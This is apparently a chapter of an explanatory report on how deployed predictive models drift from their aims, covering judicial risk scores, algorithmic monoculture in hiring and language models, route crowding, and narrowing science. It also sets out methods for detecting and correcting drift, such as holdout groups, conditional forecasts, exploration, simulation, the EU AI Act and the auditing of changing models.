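In the working-paper version by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just over the line. Yet judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, so overall incarceration stayed about the same. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, so an institution's use of a model can decline as well as grow.

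One reason was that judges had an aim that the score did not measure. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get higher scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

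Judges' discretion also had drawbacks. According to the 2024 paper, incarceration would have fallen overall if judges had strictly followed the scores. The working paper also found that racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

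Judges can also be wrong about when to depart from a model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These results rest partly on indirect estimates, because nobody can observe what a defendant held in jail would have done if released.

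Osoba and colleagues describe a similar problem in child welfare, where caseworkers overrode an improved risk model more often than its accuracy seemed to justify. Even good predictions can't achieve much if caseworkers often override them.

### When discretion limits drift

An institution's use of a model seems most likely to amplify the model's effects when a default protects staff from blame and they have little time or information of their own. Kentucky's judges received a recommendation from the state and decided within minutes. Discretion seems more likely to dampen the effects when staff form a view before they see the score and have information that the model lacks. Douglas County's teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and had the current allegations in front of them. The two places differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which of these conditions matters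 most.

Weaker uptake can help or harm, depending on the policy. Suppose the bank's loan officers ignore the threshold for half of its 1,000 high-risk borrowers, picked at random, and charge them the old rate of 8%. Fifty of those 500 borrowers default, along with 80 of the 500 who pay 14%, so the overrides reduce total defaults from 160 to 130. But if the bank's policy had been to offer the whole group a rate below 8%, and this had cut the default rate to 7%, the same overrides would have raised total defaults from 70 to 85.

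Overrides can also provide information, because the bank could compare default rates at 8% and 14% interest. Real loan officers would probably give the lower rate to people who seemed safer, so some of the difference would reflect their choice of borrowers rather than the effect of the interest rate.

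## When many institutions rely on the same model

A borrower turned down by one bank can try another. But if both banks buy their risk scores from the same company, the second will probably turn the borrower down too. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop.

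When many institutions use the same model, harm can begin immediately, even without retraining or any other feedback. Advice that is best for any one user can leave everyone worse off if they all follow it. Every institution may reject the same person, or so many people may choose the recommended option that it becomes a bad one. People may also stop exploring options the model overlooks.

### A better ranking that leads to worse hires

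In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can end up with worse employees when they share a ranking that is more accurate than their own. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left.

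One of the paper's models of error, the Mallows model, makes a ranking φ times less likely for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A higher φ therefore means a more accurate ranking. Suppose that three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 points to either firm, and that φ is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for each firm. The average value of each firm's hire is as follows:

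| Rankings used | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own | 124.1 | 124.1 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its own | 128.2 | 122.7 |
| Both use the algorithm | 123.9 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, both make slightly worse hires than before the algorithm existed.

This is because firms that rank candidates separately make separate mistakes. If the shared algorithm wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas a firm with its own ranking may notice a candidate the other missed. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, but only 11.6% of the time when each uses its own, less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which may do better to hire its first choice and rank the others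 again the next day than to hire its original second choice.

The loss in this example is a small 0.2%, and it occurs only when the algorithm is slightly better than the firms. If the algorithm's φ were above about 2.22, sharing the algorithm would improve the hires. If φ were below about 2.14, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own ranking. The losses in the paper's own examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in an example with two firms, the loss is about 4%.

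The general theorem is that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm would trap them in this way. It holds under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's first choice must be better on average than that ranking's second choice. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other standard models don't. In one of them, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another it can help.

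### Rejected by every employer

The best evidence on shared rejection comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model used the results to recommend for or against each applicant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022.

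The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. If their decisions had been independent and all at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been recommended for none of them (0.418⁴). The actual figure was 10%. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were recommended for none. One likely reason the outcomes were correlated is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so a single poor session could count against several applications.

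These rejections weren't necessarily mistakes. Some applicants may have suited few of the jobs, and the researchers had no separate measure of ability. They compared their results with an earlier study by Kline and colleagues, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that study looked independent, but Kline and colleagues had made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, so employers should agree about them more often even without a shared algorithm.

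Bommasani and colleagues ran 495 of the models on 939 applicants, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. However, few people apply for hundreds of jobs. In a simulation of wider job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Language models from different companies can also reject the same people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten chose the rival more than half the time. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models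 became better at matching skills to jobs and so agreed more often.

Every pair has a loser, so even ten perfect models would exclude about half of the candidates, and a higher exclusion rate here doesn't indicate worse judgment. The effect of age is more worrying. The researchers gave the same profile different graduation dates, and the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. An older applicant who faces this bias at one employer would probably face it again at the next.

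Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture does not necessarily leave more people unemployed. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100 candidates, ten people remain jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate the first firm passes over may be the next firm's top choice among those who remain. This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture reduces the number of jobs, but the algorithm still affects who gets them.

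### Everyone on the same road

A recommendation can also stop being good because too many people follow it. Suppose that 1,000 drivers can take a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a side road, which takes 10 minutes when it is empty and one minute more for every 50 cars. While the side road is empty, a navigation app recommends it to all 1,000 drivers at once. One driver following the advice alone would have saved ten minutes, but when all of them follow it, the trip takes 30 minutes, ten more than on the main road.

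An app that updates its advice as traffic builds up would do better, but still not well. Drivers would keep switching to the side road until it held 500 cars and took 20 minutes, the same as the main road, so nobody would gain from using it. The lowest average time, 18.75 minutes, comes from sending only 250 drivers down the side road, where they take 15 minutes, and keeping the other 750 on the main road.

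A single shared app could arrange this more easily than several competing ones, so monoculture can also be part of the solution. But the app would have to give 750 drivers a slower route than it could have offered them, and they may not accept this. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025) points out that many drivers already distrust the routes that navigation systems suggest.

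Results for one traveller can therefore poorly predict what would happen across a whole city. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) calculated that a typical low-pollution route cut a traveller's exposure by about 42% compared with the shortest route, and took about 28% longer. The calculation held traffic and pollution fixed, but according to the paper, both would change if many people followed the advice, and cars could bring pollution to the recommended routes. This is weaker evidence than the hiring data because it gives a reason to expect crowding but doesn't measure it.

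Employers that use the same algorithm can end up competing for the same candidates. In a model from *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms do much better overall if they account for this competition than if they simply follow the algorithm's recommendations.

### Research on fewer topics

Scientists who use AI tend to have more successful careers, but they may be converging on the same topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found 310,957. They then placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of that space random batches of papers covered.

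Groups of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than groups of other papers, and the difference appeared in all six sciences studied. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. An individual scientist therefore has a good reason to use AI even if it narrows the field.

The 4.63% compares two kinds of paper, and doesn't mean that science as a whole shrank by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. They used many different methods, some of them decades old, so a single shared model can't explain the result. Hao and colleagues found that data availability mattered most. AI works best where data is plentiful, and scientists who use it seem to gather around those topics. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

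Newer evidence on language models is mixed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the variety of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022, while an existing decline in the health and life sciences became much steeper. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. These were more alike than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from. However, the agents worked without scientists, who might have picked out the most unusual ideas.

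More capable AI could reverse the effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical work by Gans in which modestly capable AI encourages familiar research by making it easier, while sufficiently capable AI leads scientists to try newer questions. Most of Hao and colleagues' data predate the current generation of models, so their result may not last.

### When shared outputs become evidence

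Narrowing can become a feedback loop if people learn only about the options that a shared model recommends. In Hedden and Raghavan's example of a hiring platform, the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate, and the platform may then rate the candidate lower and stop showing the profile. Later recruiters never see it, so the platform gets no evidence that the rating was wrong. Police patrols have the same problem, but here every employer relies on the same set of records.

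When groups keep separate records, they are less likely to all give up on a good option. Suppose a group of users has a 20% chance of giving up on the better of two options after an unlucky start. If everyone shares one record, everyone gives up on the better option 20% of the time. If five groups learn independently, all five give up on it 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Hedden and Raghavan prove a general result of this kind for users who always choose the option with the best record so far. They also note that large platforms deliberately show some less promising results to learn about them, which reduces this risk.

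Language models trained partly on earlier models' text can create a similar loop. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research on cultural "lock-in", in which models' outputs reinforce their existing tendencies over time.

Asking a second model to check the first may not help much. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* warns that this can create an illusion of independent confirmation. It offers no data, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When they used a model to grade other models' answers, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If people keep the approved answers as evidence, the shared mistakes stay in the record.

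### Do competing models differ enough?

Kim and colleagues found that competition between AI companies only partly prevents monoculture. They compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

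The differences that remain can still matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated firms that each interview their top-ranked quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms all use one model, they interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants get no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Random choice would leave only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) without an interview, but employers shouldn't be held to that standard, because some applicants are unsuited to the job.

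### Can accuracy make up for lost variety?

Accuracy sometimes matters more than variety among models. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, firms made the best hires, as judged by human ratings of the résumés, when they used each AI developer's latest model. These models made fewer mistakes than a random selection of models, though their mistakes were more alike. Firms did worst when they all used a single model picked at random. The models dated from 2024, so the balance between accuracy and variety might be different for current ones.

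A shared system can also keep the benefits of variety by combining many opinions. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms that each had their own imperfect estimate of 1,000 candidates' abilities. The firms made better hires with separate estimates than with a single shared estimate of the same quality. But they did best when they all used the average of their separate estimates, because every decision then drew on every firm's information. If employers stop assessing candidates themselves because the shared system is cheaper, however, it will have no new estimates to average.

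Mathematical limits on the damage are only partly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related result in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one reached when each firm chooses for itself. That still allows a loss of up to half, although typical losses may be much smaller. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if bad hires can cost firms more than they contribute, sharing an algorithm can turn an overall gain into a loss.

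### Were human decisions independent?

Human recruiters also share biases. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. The simplest models assume that recruiters are fully independent, so they exaggerate what is lost when institutions share an algorithm.

Recruiters' biases differ in kind and degree. Bone and colleagues point out that in Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers were 2.1% less likely on average to call back Black applicants than white applicants, and that this discrimination varied greatly between companies. An applicant who faced discrimination at one company might be treated more fairly at another. If companies shared an algorithm, it could be less biased than the average employer and still leave some applicants with no fairer company to apply to.

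## How such drift can be detected and corrected

Operators of a predictive model usually watch its accuracy, calibration and error log. All three compare outputs with records, so they can look normal while the system moves away from its aim. The table shows what an operator would probably see in each case, and what else would reveal the problem.

| Cause of drift | What moves | What looks normal | What would reveal it |
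|---|---|---|---|
| The target differs from the aim, as with health costs | Nothing | Accuracy, calibration, error log | A direct measure of the aim, such as signs of illness |
| A forecast guides treatment | Calibration, until someone refits the model | AUC, which may even rise | Outcomes of similar patients treated without the forecast |
| Records come only from where the system looked | Accuracy on new records, which may rise | Calibration, error log | Outcomes from places or people picked at random |
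| Engineers retrain on outcomes the model changed | Calibration, between retrainings | Calibration just after each retraining | Old models, and a log of how staff acted on each output |
| True answers or valid steps add up to a wrong result | The user's confidence or the agent's choices, if anyone logs them | Checks of single facts and steps | A comparison of the end result with the original request |
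| Many institutions share a model | Nothing at any one institution | Each institution's accuracy | The share of people whom every institution rejects |

An error log also misses any mistake that the decision itself hides, such as rejecting an applicant who would have repaid.

Calibration gives the best warning of the three, and operators can keep that warning after retraining by running a frozen copy of the first model in the background. At the bank that raised its interest rate, the frozen copy would keep predicting 10% defaults in the high-risk group while 16% defaulted. That gap couldn't show whether the interest rate or a recession caused the extra defaults.

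### A group outside the model's influence

The most direct way to find the cause is to keep a *holdout group*, a random set of people whose treatment the model doesn't guide. Take the hospital where extra care halved a 30% risk of a complication among 1,000 similar patients a year. Suppose it now picks 100 of them at random each year, hides their scores from staff and gives them ordinary care. About 30 of the 100 would develop the complication, compared with 135 of the other 900. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24, so one year is enough to show that the program works.

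The holdout group also solves the retraining problem. If engineers train each new model only on those 100 patients, it will estimate the risk at about 30% and the program will continue. Each year, the estimate has about a 1% chance of falling below the hospital's 20% threshold through bad luck.

A holdout group leads to roughly 15 extra complications a year. Without one, the hospital's cycle of starting and stopping the care caused an average of 75 a year.

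The ethical objection to the method is that the hospital withholds care from those 15 patients, partly for the benefit of others, when it has reason to think the care would help them. This is hard to defend once the benefit is well established, so the hospital could shrink the group as evidence builds up. The objection is weaker at the start, when nobody knows whether acting on the model helps. At the cancer centre that withdrew radiotherapy from the wrong patients, a holdout group treated under the old policy would have done better than the other patients.

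Scarcity can also weaken the objection. If the hospital can afford extra care for only 900 of the 1,000 patients, 100 must go without anyway, and choosing them by lottery causes no additional harm. But a holdout group is not an option for some decisions, such as withdrawing life support.

### Randomising whole hospitals or towns

A trial that randomizes individuals can mislead if the model also affects people outside the treated group. A doctor who has seen hundreds of risk scores may start to spot the same warning signs in patients who have no score, which would make the model look less useful than it is. Crowding can make a model look more useful than it is. In the traffic example, the navigation app would save ten minutes for a few randomly chosen drivers in a trial, but giving it to everyone made the trip ten minutes longer.

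Researchers can avoid both problems by randomising whole hospitals, schools or towns, a method called *cluster randomisation*. But patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so each additional patient provides less information. If each hospital contributes *m* patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, researchers divide the total number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to find how many independent patients would provide the same information. With 20 hospitals, 100 patients at each and a correlation of 0.02, the 2,000 patients are equivalent to about 670 independent ones. Adding more patients at those 20 hospitals cannot raise that figure above 1,000.

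Hospitals can also adopt the model in random order until all have it. This partly addresses the ethical objection, since no hospital goes without the model permanently. But more hospitals have the model in later months, so researchers must separate its effect from anything else that changed over time.

A trial also needs to compare the model with a realistic alternative. In research on housing vouchers described by Liu, Raji and colleagues, Johnson and Zhang call this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Without a model, agencies usually use priority categories, which may favour people with local ties or health needs. A model could allocate vouchers better than random selection but worse than those categories.

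### Comparing before and after

The cheapest method is to compare outcomes before and after an organisation adopts a model. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite one such comparison, which suggested that deaths fell after a hospital sepsis warning system was introduced. They contrast that system with the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside test and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't directly show whether patients did better or worse.

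Other changes can easily distort a before-and-after comparison. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced a risk assessment in 2017. But Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms by prosecutors.

Comparison with a similar organisation that didn't adopt a model can help separate the policy's effect from other changes. Defaults at the bank rose from 280 to 340. If defaults at a similar bank with no model rose from 280 to 320, the first bank's policy would account for about 20 of its 60 extra defaults. This assumes that defaults at the two banks would otherwise have risen by the same amount, which nobody can check directly.

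### Forecasts for each possible action

Another approach is to change what the model predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a deliberately simple example about Covid-19. A forecaster announces the probability of a surge in cases. If it is above 50%, officials impose social distancing, which prevents the surge. Otherwise they do nothing and cases surge, so no single forecast can be right.

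The forecaster can solve this by forecasting a certain surge if officials don't choose distancing and no surge if they do. Officials choose distancing, cases stay low, and both forecasts are correct. The announcement still affects what happens, but only through the officials' choice, which each forecast takes as given. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures separately for different pollution scenarios.

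This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. If an alarming forecast also made people stay at home without an order, the forecast for "no distancing" could again change its own outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that unless the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome, knowing which factors can affect which others isn't enough to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. When forecasters can't block every route, they can limit the forecast to the short period before officials have time to respond.

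Conditional forecasts would give the bank the two estimates it never had at the same time, a 10% risk of default at 8% interest and a 16% risk at 14%.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

Nobody can check the forecast for the action that officials reject, which can give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose that a surge is 20% likely with distancing and 90% likely without it, and that officials choose whichever option has the lower forecast. Two forecasters are judged by their average squared error:

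- An honest forecaster announces 20% and 90%. Officials choose distancing, and the average error is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.
- A dishonest one announces 95% and 90%. Officials reject distancing, and the average error is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

The dishonest forecast scores better because it steers officials to the more predictable outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules generally can't guarantee correct forecasts when the forecasts affect outcomes, and offer two solutions.

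The first correction is to score the forecaster on whether a surge happens as well as on accuracy. If the forecaster loses 1 point for a surge, plus the squared error of the forecast, the honest forecaster loses 0.36 points on average and the dishonest one loses 0.99.

The second version measures only the gap between the forecast and the true rate, not how unpredictable the outcome is. For a forecast *f* and two independent cases with outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂, each either 0 or 1, the product (*f* − *y*₁)(*f* − *y*₂) equals the square of that gap on average. For the coin that responded to its own forecast, the accurate forecast of 75% would get the better score, 0, while the exaggerated one of 83% would score 0.004. This version needs at least two cases under the same forecast. A bank has thousands of such cases, but a country forecasting an epidemic may have only one.

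Staff may also disregard estimates of this kind. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that suggested the employment program with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

### Correcting for a model's influence

When an organisation can't run a trial, it may still be able to estimate what would happen without its model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, define two quantities that it would want to know:

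- The *deployment effect* is the average outcome with the model minus the average outcome without it.
- The *retraining effect* is the average outcome with the new model minus the average outcome with the old one.

At the hospital with the extra care, deploying the first model lowered the complication rate by 15 percentage points. Retraining then raised it by 15 points, because the new model led the hospital to stop the extra care.

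The researchers show that an organisation can't calculate these effects without an experiment or further assumptions. Their method needs records from periods with and without the model, covering whatever the model changes that then affects outcomes, such as the care each patient received.

Suppose that the hospital's staff used to give extra care to 10% of these patients on their own judgement, and now give it to 80% because of the model. This year, 15% of patients with the care and 30% of those without it develop the complication, or 18% overall. A model retrained on these results would estimate the risk at 18%, below the 20% threshold. Engineers can instead combine this year's results with the old pattern of care:

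0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 30% = 28.5%

Engineers can estimate the risk that patients would face if the hospital switched the model off. When there are many kinds of patient, they first fit a model that predicts complications from each patient's condition and care, then average its predictions over the care that such patients used to receive. They need old records of care but not of complications. The filter for police records similarly depends on knowing where officers went.

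The estimate will be wrong if staff decided who received care using information that isn't in the files. For example, if they withheld care mainly from patients who looked well, the 30% would understate everyone else's risk. The method also fails if all patients now receive the care, since the hospital then has no current results for patients who go without it.

### Trying options the model would reject

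An organisation can collect the missing results by sometimes acting against its model's recommendation. Researchers call this *exploration*. A lender might approve a few rejected applicants at random, and a police force might send some patrols to areas with low predicted crime.

The bank could charge a random half of its 1,000 high-risk borrowers the old rate of 8%, as its loan officers did when they ignored the threshold. If the higher rate causes the extra defaults, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in default rates would run from about 2 to 10 percentage points. On loans of $10,000, the bank would give up about $228,000 in interest and prevent 30 defaults.

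A smaller experiment would take longer to show an effect. With 100 borrowers a year at the old rate, the first year's interval would run from about 0 to 12 points, so the bank couldn't rule out that the rate had no effect. After five years, the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points.

A little exploration may not be enough. If the single police officer in the urn model visited area A on 5% of days, the officer would go there 18 times a year and find about two crimes, too few to tell a crime rate of 10% from one of 20%.

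Exploration raises the same ethical question as a holdout group, but the people chosen aren't always worse off. In the bank's experiment, they get a cheaper loan.

### Simulating the future before release

Developers can also look for feedback loops before anyone uses a system. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this, which they describe in *FairSense*. It works in three steps:

1. Developers list their design choices, such as a loan threshold, and the facts they are unsure about, such as how much a default lowers a credit score.
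2. The tool simulates many possible histories for each combination.
3. It ranks the choices and facts by how much they affect fairness in the long run.

In the paper's lending example, one group starts with lower credit scores, and a bank approves more people from that group to give both groups the same approval rate. If they default more often, their scores fall faster, so a system that looks fair on the first day can become unfair later.

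The tool repeats each simulation until the margin of error is at most 5% of the average result. If the standard deviation is half the average, this takes about 385 runs. Five uncertain settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations, which together require nearly 400,000 runs.

The simulated world doesn't have to be accurate, because the purpose is to find out which choices and facts matter most. The bank might learn that the outcome depends mostly on how borrowers respond to higher interest, and then measure that response with an experiment. But a simulation can't reveal a feedback loop that its developers left out. If the bank assumed that interest rates had no effect on defaults, running the simulation more times wouldn't reveal the problem.

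### What the law requires

The main rules on AI in Europe and on medical software in the United States focus on how well a system performs. They generally do not require an organisation to measure whether the system makes people better off.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions feedback loops. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the article's current text. The article requires high-risk systems to be consistently accurate throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions to state how accurate they are. Developers of systems that "continue to learn" after release must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

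Many of the problems in the earlier examples could fall outside this rule. The radiotherapy model did harm without learning anything after its release. The bank did retrain its model, but on accurate estimates, so a regulator might not consider them biased.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also report serious incidents, which a recital describes as incidents or malfunctions that lead to harm such as death or serious damage to health. Incident reporting is a form of outcome monitoring, but it depends on someone linking a particular harm to the system. At the cancer centre, 20 more patients in every 200 died, but no single death would have looked like a malfunction.

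The European Union amended the Act on 8 July 2026. It left Article 15 unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for official guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
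| 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. How many stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators count routine retraining as a significant change.

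Two other parts of the Act come closer to the aim. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private organisations, including certain lenders, to assess how a high-risk system could harm people before first using it. They must update the assessment if circumstances change, but they don't have to compare outcomes with and without the system. The new Article 4a lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for some kinds of bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs, but it doesn't require them to look.

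The Act's record-keeping rules could also leave gaps. Developers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A school that wanted to check an eighth-grade forecast of graduation would need the logs for at least four years.

Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. A manufacturer that follows the plan can then update the device's software without a new application. The FDA can set performance requirements for those updates, but the law doesn't require a trial after each one to test whether patients do better. Wu and colleagues reviewed medical AI devices that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2020 and found hardly any evaluations carried out after the devices came into use, according to Boeken and colleagues' 2024 paper.

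### When an audit goes out of date

Even a good evaluation may be out of date because the model has since changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) argues that an audit of a language model expires when the company running the model makes changes. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year, during which the tool may change.

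Facchini asked language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in their names and universities. He made 248,400 requests in three rounds over 13 months. Two of the four models tested in September 2025 had been retired a year later, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same name but gave a different pattern of results.

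GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names disappeared. The overall pattern changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the study's strictest test. Facchini couldn't tell what the company had altered.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 sets of results, although the exact figures changed. It could also shrink on one measure while growing on another. Among start-ups that DeepSeek's older model funded, founders from elite universities received €30,435 more on average. With its successor, the gap was only €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have reported an improvement, even though the gap in the chance of getting any money at all had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

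These changes came from the companies that supply the models, not from feedback. They still make drift harder to detect, because an organisation that doesn't know which model it was using can't trace a change in outcomes to its own decisions. Facchini recommends recording the model version behind every response and repeating an audit whenever the model changes.

Organisations may get little warning of such changes. The companies in the study promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and none of their contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In both cases that Facchini could check, a company that had promised six months gave three. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of its underlying model, but Facchini finds no minimum notice period in the Act.

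Trials can go out of date in the same way. The bank's smaller experiment would take about five years, and a model from an outside supplier could change several times in that time. A permanent holdout group is less affected by this, because the comparison is always between people with and without whichever version is in use. But each version may then have too few cases to measure its effect clearly, and combining results across versions makes sense only if their effects are similar.
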